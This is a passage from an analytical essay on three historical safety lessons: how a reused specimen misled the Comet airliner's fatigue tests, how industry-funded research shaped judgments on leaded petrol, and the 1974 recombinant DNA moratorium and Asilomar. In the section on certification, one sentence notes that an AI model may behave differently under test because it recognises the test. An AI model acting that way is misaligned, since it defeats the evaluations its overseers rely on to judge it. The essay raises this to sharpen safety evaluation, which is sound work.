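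In June 1953 the Board proposed a new fatigue standard, under which a cabin should survive 15,000 applications of somewhat more than its working pressure. The extra pressure allowed for scatter. De Havilland resumed testing its front section that July and applied roughly the working pressure about 16,000 more times. By September the total had reached 18,000, which probably includes the earlier 2,000. The test ended when the metal skin cracked from fatigue at the corner of a window.

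De Havilland wanted the Comet to last 10,000 flights, or about ten years, and in July 1953 no Comet had made more than about 800. The company concluded that it had an ample margin. Its test had correctly shown that the cabin would crack at a window corner but greatly overestimated how long that would take.

### How an overload lengthened the specimen's life

The designers had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, less than half of the roughly 65,000 that would break the metal. But this was an average over a strip two or three inches wide. Government engineers later estimated that the stress at the very edge was about 43,000. De Havilland objected that the test at double pressure would then have raised the stress there to 86,000, about 30% more than the metal could bear, yet the specimen had survived.

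The simplest explanation for why the specimen lasted so long is the effect of the double-pressure test on the metal at the window corners. As the pressure rises towards double, the metal at a corner reaches its elastic limit first and stretches permanently instead of breaking, while the metal around it takes up more of the load. When the engineers release the pressure, the surrounding skin springs back to its original size and squeezes the stretched patch, which is now slightly too big for its place. The next time the cabin fills to its normal pressure, some of the pull only undoes this squeeze. The peak tension at the corner is much lower than before, so a crack takes many more flights to develop.

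This change is too small to see. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes it as cold-working. No Comet in service had been tested at double pressure, so the metal at its window corners had not received this accidental treatment. To prove the cabin's strength, de Havilland had tested the specimen well beyond what the rules required, which made it unsuitable for measuring the cabin's fatigue life.

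The court called the overload "a partial explanation" and said there could be no direct proof. The test section also differed from a real cabin in being incomplete, so it needed a stiff wall across its open end to hold pressure. The windows of interest were close to that wall, which would have affected the stress around them, though the assessors could not tell whether it made the structure stronger or weaker. Scatter, the variation in life between identical structures, may also have contributed. Experience suggested that the longest-lived of a set might last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. But the test section's 18,000 cycles is 20 times the 900 flights of the shortest-lived Comet, so scatter alone does not easily explain the difference.

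Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the court he had known that an earlier overload might lengthen the specimen's life. He accepted the result because 18,000 cycles was far more than any aircraft in the fleet had flown or would soon fly. The court thought this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time, but the FAA describes the reuse of the specimen as the "significant misstep". Harper needed an estimate of how much an overload could lengthen the specimen's life, but he does not seem to have had one. Without it, a cabin that would soon wear out could pass as easily as a durable one, so passing was weak evidence of safety, as with the less accurate test in the earlier Bayes example.

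### Three accidents

The first Comet to break up in passenger service did so in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, six minutes after take-off, and all 43 people aboard died. An Indian court blamed severe gusts or the pilot's handling of the controls. The British inquiry saw no sufficient reason to disagree, so this crash is poor evidence of cabin fatigue. Popular accounts often group it with the next two crashes anyway.

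On 10 January 1954 the Comet that had flown the type's first passenger service left Rome for London. It was climbing through about 27,000 feet when its captain's radio message to another aircraft stopped mid-sentence. The Comet fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. Two months earlier, after repairing a door, engineers had tested the cabin at 11 pounds per square inch, a third above its working pressure, and it had held. The test could show that the cabin was strong enough that day, but not how many more flights it would survive.

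The third accident happened on 8 April 1954, when a Comet on charter to South African Airways, again climbing out of Rome, crashed near Naples and killed 21 people. The aircraft had made 900 pressurised flights, and its cabin had passed a test at 11 pounds per square inch less than eight weeks before the crash. Since the previous accident, the airline and the authorities had grounded the Comets, modified them, and returned them to service.

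### Back in service without a cause

The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), which owned the fleet, suspended its normal Comet passenger services after the Elba crash. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, led by BOAC's Charles Abell, looked for possible causes. They considered vibration of the control surfaces, faults in the flying controls, structural failure in gusts, fatigue, sudden loss of cabin pressure, and engine fire.

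That list included both fatigue and a burst cabin, but the committee did not connect them. Its members were thinking of fatigue in the wings, where cracks had recently appeared in a test on the first prototype. Abell explained that a cabin undergoes far fewer changes of load than a wing. When the committee considered a burst cabin, it worried mainly about defective window panels. De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin, so the test made the true cause harder to find.

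The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. The companies made many modifications, including fitting steel plates around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, although no engine of this type had ever lost one. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote to the minister that these changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, admitted on 5 March that nobody had found a satisfactory cause, and that the Calcutta and Elba crashes might share one. It still recommended a return to normal service, reasoning that everyone had done all that was humanly possible. The minister agreed, and flights resumed on 23 March, 16 days before the Naples crash.

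The court blamed nobody for this decision. At the time, only one Comet accident was unexplained, and authorities in Britain and elsewhere did not normally ground an entire aircraft type after a single unexplained loss. The officials also expected the navy to recover much less of the Elba wreckage than it eventually did.

These points are a fair defence against a charge of recklessness, but they do not make the decision well founded. Modifying every suspected part makes an aircraft safer only if one of those parts is the real cause, and the officials had little evidence that one was. More evidence was already on its way. The engines from the Elba aircraft reached de Havilland's engine works two days before flights resumed and showed no sign of a failure that could have started the accident. The front of the cabin reached the investigators on 15 April, a week after the Naples crash.

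Getting an answer might not have taken long. The first grounding lasted 71 days. After the second crash, near Naples, investigators took at most 67 days from deciding to test a whole cabin to seeing it fail. A test begun in January might have taken longer, because investigators would not have had a second crash to direct their attention or the full resources of a government laboratory. Even so, the first grounding was long enough for such a test, if anyone had thought it worth doing.

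### The water tank at Farnborough

BOAC stopped all Comet flights again after the Naples crash, and the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. The minister responsible for military supply asked Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, to investigate. Both aircraft had broken up at about the same stage of a climb from Rome, and the second had already received the modifications, which made many of the previously suspected causes less likely. On 18 April Hall decided to put a complete cabin through repeated pressure cycles, as one line of inquiry among several.

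His team used Comet G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. They placed its cabin in a tank 112 feet long, 20 feet wide and 16 feet high, according to a Farnborough description held by Learning on Screen. They filled the tank and the cabin with water together, so that the water's weight would not distort the structure, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate a climb. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it splits with little violence, and engineers can see where the crack began. With air, the cabin would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence. Machinery also flexed the wings to imitate gusts, and about once every 1,000 simulated flights the team raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch.

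The cabin failed after another 1,830 simulated flights, 3,060 in all. The split began at the corner of an escape hatch. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, which showed that a crack had been open there for several cycles before it suddenly spread. Percy Walker, head of Farnborough's structures department, thought 3,060 flights in the tank might correspond to about 2,500 in service, because the test left out some sources of wear, such as engine vibration.

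De Havilland then repaired the cabin, and Hall's team attached strain gauges, which measure how much metal stretches, near the window corners. The readings gave the estimate of 43,000 pounds per square inch. Meanwhile, the team dropped wooden models of the Comet from a balloon to learn how its pieces would have fallen. From these tests and the location of the wreckage, they concluded that some of the cabin might lie further back along the flight path. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the roof from the Elba aircraft. It held two small windows that covered radio aerials, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one of them. Paint marks and scratches on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still intact.

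| Cabin | Highest known pressure, as a multiple of working pressure | Pressure cycles before failure | Where the failure began |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2 | about 18,000 | Window corner |
| Farnborough test aircraft | 1.33 | 3,060 | Escape hatch corner |
| Elba aircraft | 1.33 | 1,290 | Aerial window in the roof |
| Naples aircraft | 1.33 | 900 | Unknown |

The tank result alone did not settle the cause of the crashes. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at about 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, a news report from November 1954, describes the Board's lawyer pressing Walker on the same point. Walker told the court that the three lifetimes differed by only a little more than three to one, well within normal scatter. Tye could not name a cause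 that the investigators had missed, and the wreckage was strong independent evidence of fatigue. The court attributed the Elba crash to fatigue without hesitation, but said only that the Naples crash may have had the same cause, because that aircraft lay too deep to salvage.

### Were square windows to blame?

Aerossurance disputes the popular account that the Comets crashed because they had square passenger windows, since the known failures began at an aerial window and an escape hatch. Engineers have continued to argue about the cause. In *Readers letters*, from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, one correspondent discusses a claim that a rectangular opening in the roof was to blame, and recalls that as an apprentice in 1954 he saw de Havilland concentrate on windows and hatches.

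The popular account is wrong about which openings failed, but partly right about their shape. Stress builds up at tight corners, and the FAA describes the aerial windows and the escape hatch as "squarish" too. In the court's broader explanation, the stress around all these openings was so high that a small imperfection, such as the edge of a bolt hole, could start a crack. Rounder windows would have helped, but the cabin also needed thicker metal to reduce the stress around them.

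### What changed in certification

De Havilland had tested seriously and in good faith. The court found no negligence, and the company had exceeded the strength requirements of the day. The test was misleading because the specimen no longer matched the cabins in service. An AI model may behave differently under test because it recognises the test, but the Comet shows that a test can mislead even when this is impossible.

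During the inquiry, the Air Registration Board addressed this by announcing that it would require tests on complete cabins, and at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. In 1956 a revised British rule required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. The court also recommended much wider use of strain gauges so that designers could check calculated stresses against measured ones. Walker (1956) wrote in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* that the Comet tests had shown that cabin fatigue could be more critical than engineers had generally supposed.

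De Havilland published what it had learned and discussed it with other manufacturers. It planned thicker skins and redesigned openings for its own aircraft, and a larger Comet began passenger service in October 1958. By then, designers were also changing how they guarded against structural failure. The Comet had followed the "safe-life" approach, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and repair or replace it before then. If they overestimate that life, as de Havilland did, the part may fail without warning. Boeing and other manufacturers adopted "fail-safe" designs, in which other parts can carry the load if one breaks, and the structure can stop or divert a growing crack. Modern rules combine the two approaches and require an aircraft to remain safe with specified damage until the next inspection can find it.

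## Leaded petrol: safety research paid for by the seller

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and for roughly the next forty years a laboratory they funded supplied most of the research on whether it was safe. Leaded petrol did most of its harm slowly and left no wreckage, whereas the Comet's weakness killed passengers within two years of its first commercial flight, and government engineers soon had a burst cabin to examine.

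### Why lead went into petrol

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and the hot gas pushes the piston back. An engine that squeezes the mixture harder gets more work out of each gallon. But with the petrol of the early 1920s, a harder squeeze could make the mixture burn 60 to 70 times faster than normal. Drivers heard this as a knock, and much of the energy heated the cylinder walls.

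Charles Kettering of General Motors led the search for an additive that would stop this. He described the search at a government conference in May 1925, recorded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). Iodine worked at about 3% of the fuel, and aniline, a chemical used in dyes, worked at 2%, but there was not enough of either available. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, worked at about one part in 1,300. Kettering expected engines designed for the new fuel to be at least 50% more efficient.

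Lead had alternatives. Kettering himself said that alcohol allowed high compression without knock. An oil executive told the conference that 70% of the petrol sold in Baltimore in 1923 was blended with benzol, which is also poisonous. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that General Motors chose lead over other workable additives. Executives later claimed that there was no alternative. Kovarik calls this claim false in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*.

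### What doctors already knew about lead

Lead had poisoned painters, typesetters and other workers for generations. It builds up in the body, so a small daily dose can eventually cause illness, and the early symptoms are vague. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, told the conference that doctors had seen the effects of lead dust in workplaces for more than a century.

Tetraethyl lead added a new danger because the concentrated liquid evaporates and soaks through skin, so it could quickly poison the people who made or mixed it. After an engine burns it, the lead leaves the exhaust as a fine dust of ordinary lead compounds. Anyone near traffic could breathe in that dust, which would act slowly, like other lead.

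In October 1922, the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service about lead dust in busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the response through government files. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the responsible division objected that they might take a year and proposed relying on the industry's data. The Surgeon General then asked the chemical company DuPont, which would make the lead compound, whether anyone had considered public health. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but he was confident that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect. When sales began about a month later, on 1 February 1923, the companies were walking blind on exhaust because they had no measurements to support their belief.

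General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. It asked the Bureau not to issue progress reports, and in June 1924 it gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, the new company that sold the additive, asked for the right to approve the manuscripts, and the Bureau agreed. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters, in case the letters leaked to the newspapers.

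### The worker deaths

At General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, managers watched workers for the usual signs of lead poisoning. Midgley later admitted that this had been "quite deceptive", because those signs appeared only after a man was seriously ill. Two workers died there. At DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, more than 300 people fell ill over two years, according to a *New York Times* report that Rosner and Markowitz cite. Workers called the plant "the House of the Butterflies" because their poisoned colleagues snatched at insects that were not there.

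The deaths became a national story in October 1924, when five men died within days at a Standard Oil laboratory at Bayway, New Jersey. Of the 49 workers there, another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Speakers at the 1925 conference put total deaths across all sites at 11 to 15, while *The Ethyl conflict & the media* reports at least 17.

The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that the exhaust posed no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a public health professor at Harvard, called the report inadequate. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Rosner and Markowitz date the suspension to the end of the conference on 20 May, but delegates there said sales had already stopped.

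### Kehoe's standard

Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, had begun examining the Dayton workers in June 1924, after the deaths there. He also worked on the company's case for the conference. A list of documents filed with *Progress Report No. VI* (1925) of the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning names Kehoe as the person who prepared Ethyl's summary of the hazards.

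Kehoe promised that distribution would stop immediately if anyone showed "an actual hazard" from the fuel or its exhaust. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material because of opinions. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and also asked for facts instead of fears.

Several doctors wanted the opposite rule. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead across the country each year, and he thought someone must first prove this was not poisonous. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated that a person in a busy New York street might inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours. One milligram a day was thought almost certain to cause poisoning.

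The two rules lead to different decisions only while good evidence is missing. Kehoe's rule lets sales continue in the meantime, so a seller has little reason to hurry the research. This problem is worse with a slow poison, because proof that satisfies everyone may take decades. The opposite rule can be too strict. Haven Emerson, a public health professor at Columbia, wanted proof of harmlessness "beyond doubt" before a new chemical went on sale, and hardly any product could meet that demand. Aub's version, which required a thorough investigation before sales resumed, was more practical.

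### The comparison group had lead in it too

To find out whether leaded petrol raises people's lead levels, a researcher needs to compare its users with people who have not absorbed lead from other sources. Kehoe had twice failed to find such a group by the end of the conference.

His unexposed laboratory animals turned out to contain lead. Ethyl had recalled small cans of its concentrated fluid from garages, and some had ended up in the room where he kept the animals. He took more care with his human comparison group, recruiting men through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded petrol. One doctor asked about their past jobs, another examined them, and chemists tested their urine and faeces without knowing either doctor's findings. The first ten men all had lead in their samples, in amounts similar to those in ten men who had worked with the fuel.

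Kehoe said the result surprised him as much as anybody, but he concluded that the amounts of lead in exposed people were not particularly important, because people with no known exposure had as much. Aub and Edsall replied that normal people do not excrete lead. Aub had examined bones from 26 amputees and found lead in only seven, most of whom had been exposed in the past. Edsall said Kehoe must have overlooked something or made a technical error, and his study should be set aside.

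Edsall and Aub were probably wrong about the measurements, since later work also found lead in people with no known exposure. But Kehoe drew the wrong conclusion from those measurements. Suppose a person untouched by industry would carry 1 unit of lead, that paint, pipes, food and dust have already raised everyone to 100, and that a garage job adds 5. Comparing 105 with 100 makes the job look harmless. The comparison can show how much lead the job adds, but it cannot show whether 100 is safe, because nobody in the study has less. As more cars burn leaded fuel, the comparison group's level also rises, which hides part of the effect.

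Kehoe later built this inference into a general theory. In the 1930s he found lead in the food and excreta of Mexican villagers who lived far from heavy traffic, and took this as further evidence that lead was a natural part of human life. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so the finding showed only that lead exposure was common. He came to argue that the body excretes lead about as fast as it takes it in, and that adults were safe below about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

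### The 1926 committee

After the conference, the Surgeon General appointed seven experts, including Edsall, to investigate. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had about seven months. Leftover supplies of leaded petrol in Ohio allowed it to study 252 men, and most of the examiners did not know which group each man belonged to. One test measured lead in the ash of the men's faeces.

| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
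|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Workers in two industries with heavy lead dust | 61 | over 80% |

Drivers seemed to absorb no extra lead. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol absorbed somewhat more than those who did not, but none showed definite symptoms of poisoning. The committee therefore found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided it was properly regulated.

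The people in the comparison groups again had lead in their bodies, as did ten employees of the Public Health Service's own laboratory in Washington who had no known exposure. The committee attributed this lead to various accidental exposures, but it had no lead-free people for comparison.

The study was also small. It found no clear poisoning among 134 men who used or handled leaded petrol. Even if 2.2% of such men had become recognisably ill, a study this size would have found no cases about one time in twenty. That rate would mean 22,000 cases among a million people with similar exposure. The study included only adults, who had typically been exposed for about two years.

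The committee knew most of this. It warned that wider use might create different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

### How the seller came to supply the evidence

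Kehoe carried out the follow-up instead of the government. Rosner and Markowitz quote him as saying that, since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies under Public Health Service supervision. A delegate from the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, had asked the conference to insist on public funding alone. Kehoe's 1928 report for Ethyl found no evidence of a hazard.

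From 1930 to 1965 Kehoe worked at the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati, which General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl helped fund. Other researchers had less money and less access to exposed workers, so he became the main authority on how much lead was safe. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes industry-funded scientists as the guardians of the criteria for judging lead's effects. By Kovarik's account, leaded fuel made up 90% of American petrol between 1930 and 1976.

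This arrangement could mislead people even if Kehoe was honest. He reported his awkward results openly in 1925 and told the conference that his data were not conclusive. But his sponsor was interested in factory safety and in adults with obvious symptoms, so he studied those most. A finding of "no evidence of harm" from such research gives false reassurance about children in cities. AI developers' reports on the safety of their own models raise a similar question about who chooses what to test.

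### Patterson and the children

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident. In the 1950s he was measuring traces of lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, his equipment and even his skin kept contaminating the samples. He had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory, which let him tell natural lead from contamination, something Kehoe had been unable to do.

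In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would in a natural environment. He based this on the amount of lead in rocks and several assumptions, so it was open to challenge. More direct evidence came in 1969, when he and two colleagues reported that recent Greenland snow contained more than 200 times as much lead as ice from about 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. In 1979 his group found that modern skeletons held roughly 500 times as much lead as those of ancient Peruvians. The people Kehoe had treated as unexposed had therefore been exposed to lead too.

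High lead levels do not by themselves prove harm, and evidence of harm came largely from children. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared schoolchildren near Boston, none with obvious lead poisoning, by the lead in their shed baby teeth. The 58 children with the most lead had an average IQ of 102.1, against 106.6 for 100 children with little, after adjustment for differences such as the parents' education. Poorer families often had more lead around them, so critics questioned whether the adjustment was good enough. In 2005 a pooled analysis of 1,333 children from seven long-running studies found a similar pattern. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and the higher level is an eighth of Kehoe's threshold for adults.

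The average American had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the 1970s. Between 1976 and 1980, the average fell from about 15 to about 9 as refiners used less lead. A natural level would not have fallen that much in four years. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, also attributes premature deaths in adults to leaded petrol and states that no level of lead is safe.

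The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol on 23 February 1972. Cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, did as much as the limit to end leaded petrol, because lead ruins the converters. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* places the switch to these cars in 1975. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

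### Was the evidence simply uncertain?

In 1925 nobody knew that a child with no symptoms could lose IQ points to lead, or how little lead a person would naturally carry. Chemists could not have settled either question easily. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, methods sensitive enough to measure such small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

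People knew that lead accumulates, that low-level poisoning is easy to miss, and that traffic would spread lead dust. The industry's allies played this down. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who also consulted for Ethyl, wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that reported "complete safety" for the public. Frederick Flinn, who studied the fuel for Ethyl at Columbia University, wrote privately that he was convinced there was some hazard and asked his correspondent to keep this confidential.

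For decades, nobody studied the long-term effects on the public, especially children. Better instruments would have helped, but even in 1926 the government could have followed a few thousand families and compared their health as traffic grew. Such a study might have missed small losses of IQ.

Defenders of leaded petrol can fairly say that the evidence was uncertain when the committee reported. The president of the American Public Health Association saw nothing in city health statistics to justify a ban. Edsall had told the conference that a hazard was clearly shown, yet eight months later he signed the report that let sales resume. Given the committee's findings, resuming sales cautiously with close monitoring was defensible.

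Uncertainty is a poor excuse for starting sales in 1923 without any data. It is an even poorer excuse for the companies and the government leaving the question largely to Kehoe after 1926, because the committee had already said what it did not know and how to find out. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, when the EPA drafted its limit in the early 1970s, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly. One of the first who did had few published studies to back him up.

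## Recombinant DNA: a pause to find out

American companies sold leaded petrol before anyone had measured the lead in its exhaust. Half a century later, molecular biologists knew just as little about the dangers of a new technique for moving genes between species, but in 1974 they agreed to put off some experiments until they knew more. The danger turned out to be small, and people still disagree about whether the pause was wise or wasteful.

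### Why biologists worried about a gut bacterium

By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA and left "sticky" ends, so a piece from one organism would readily join a piece from another to form recombinant DNA. To copy a piece of foreign DNA, a researcher could attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own, and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium. The foreign DNA was then copied as the bacteria multiplied. By 1974 researchers had copied frog and fruit-fly DNA this way.

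*E. coli* lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a laboratory strain carried a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or tumours, it might escape and pass that gene on. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also records less obvious fears. Gut bacteria that could digest cellulose might remove the fibre from people's diets and so cause bowel disease. The Stanford biologist Allan Campbell thought it extremely unlikely that nitrogen-fixing genes would cause a catastrophe by getting into new species, but that such a catastrophe could be worse than a few thousand extra cancer deaths.

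Nobody could estimate these risks from past accidents, because there had been none of this kind. Judging the risks also required knowledge of viruses, bacteria and the spread of disease, and few people in the debate knew all three.

### The experiment that Berg postponed

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. His doctoral student Janet Mertz planned to copy the virus's genes in *E. coli*. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, was alarmed that anyone would put cancer genes into a bacterium that lives in people, and telephoned Berg to say so.

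According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz had not seriously considered this risk before. She already had doubts about genetic engineering, and she told Berg she would not continue the project. Berg at first saw no real danger. He discussed the question with colleagues and friends. His laboratory joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA, but he decided not to put the combined DNA into bacteria.

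Until Pollack's call, Berg's group was close to walking blind. They had no evidence about whether the new bacteria would be dangerous, and they had not looked for any. Pollack had nothing to lose if the experiment stopped, and he later said he would probably have rationalised away his concern if it had affected his own work. Grace reports that Berg and two other prominent biologists, James Watson and Maxine Singer, noticed the same habit in their colleagues, who thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Researchers do know more about their own experiments, but if that fully explained the pattern, a good discussion among experts should have removed most of the disagreement.

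At first, few laboratories had the skill to make recombinant DNA. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described a much easier method at a scientific meeting. Berg later said it was simple enough for a high-school class. The scientists at the meeting were excited but worried, and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy set up a committee chaired by Berg.

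### The 1974 halt

The committee published its advice in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For other animal DNA, which might contain sequences related to tumour viruses, they asked scientists only to think carefully before going ahead.

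They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any experimental data existed. They therefore asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments that would measure the hazards. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. Two of the 11 signers, Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the easier method and so had much to lose from a halt.

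Nobody could enforce the request, and many scientists protested. Everyone still complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *DOOMSDAY* mentions a precedent from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that Germany might use. But those physicists wanted secrecy and continued their experiments, whereas the biologists published freely and stopped some of theirs.

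### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists (134 according to *Time*) met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the halt. Lawyers, officials and journalists also attended. The scientists still had very little data. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) opens with a recollection of the conference in which the analysis of benefits and hazards was "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance".

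On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone. Berg recalled that some of the audience "blanched", and that afterwards most people felt they had to recommend something. The organisers expected to lose a vote and tried to avoid one. Participants insisted on voting, and a large majority supported the proposals. Cohen, Watson and Joshua Lederberg voted against, although Cohen and Watson had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak, so the show of hands may overstate how much the scientists agreed.

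The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) concluded that most of the research could go ahead, provided that the containment matched the estimated risk. The organisers proposed four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions | Host bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary |
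| Low | DNA from most cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | Safest available |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, filters, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Weakened |
| High | Some experiments with disease-causing organisms | Air locks, showers on leaving, exhaust air burned or filtered | Weakened and rigorously tested |

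The organisers wanted researchers to put off a few experiments, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous organisms or genes for toxins. They also ruled out batches of more than 10 litres if the bacteria could make something harmful. On the organisers' risk scale, the SV40 experiment that Berg had postponed would have been a moderate risk, so a laboratory could have done it with weakened bacteria and the right equipment.

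The NIH adopted guidelines on the same principle in 1976. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, they strictly controlled gene splicing in universities but allowed low-risk experiments on an open bench. Anyone who took NIH money had to comply. Companies did not have to, but David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, recalled that they followed every recommendation. Universities were less consistent, and Yi mentions that researchers at Boyer's university broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

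### Bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory

The scientists at Asilomar trusted a biological barrier most. Geneticists would breed bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and use plasmids that could not move into other bacteria. If someone spilled a culture or washed it down a drain, the organisms should die before they spread.

This helps because the reductions in risk from separate barriers multiply. Suppose good laboratory practice cuts the number of escaping bacteria a thousandfold, and a weakened strain is a million times less likely than a normal one to survive outside. Together they reduce the danger a billionfold, as long as the two barriers fail independently. But if the strain is only a thousand times less likely to survive, the reduction is a millionfold, and the danger is a thousand times greater than the laboratory's scientists believe.

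The organisers foresaw this problem and told researchers to test weakened strains rigorously before relying on them. But Grace reports that the strains were less weakened than scientists believed at the time. If the feared organisms had been real, the strains would have given false reassurance.

She also points out that containment helps much less against the worst dangers. Suppose an organism would escape about once a month, and new precautions halve that rate. If it causes a mild stomach ache, there will be half as many outbreaks, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, the precautions delay that by about a month.

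### Experiments to measure the danger

For Pollack's fear to come true, bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes would have to escape and survive in someone's gut. The viral DNA would then have to get out of the bacteria, enter human cells and start an infection or a tumour. Researchers could test parts of this sequence in animals.

Israel, Chan and colleagues used polyoma, a tumour virus that infects mice. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), they first measured how infectious the virus's DNA was on its own. When injected into mice, bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than whole virus. It was still potent, with a typical infective dose of between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. But animals that ate micrograms of it, at least a thousand times that dose, did not become infected.

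This was reassuring, since people would be much more likely to swallow escaped DNA than to inject it. However, bacteria living in the gut might release viral DNA for weeks, rather than in a single meal. The team therefore also put polyoma DNA into *E. coli* and tested for tumours in hamsters.

An article in Grist reports the historian Susan Wright's charge that scientists planned such tests partly for political effect. In the transcript of a planning meeting, one participant says that using known disease-causing bacteria would make more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Wright also said that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, and that these results never appeared in a major journal. The claim about publication is doubtful, because the team published its hamster tests in *Science* in September 1979, though Wright may have meant other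 results. Her charge about political motives is more serious, since a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety if researchers chose the experiment because they expected it to reassure people.

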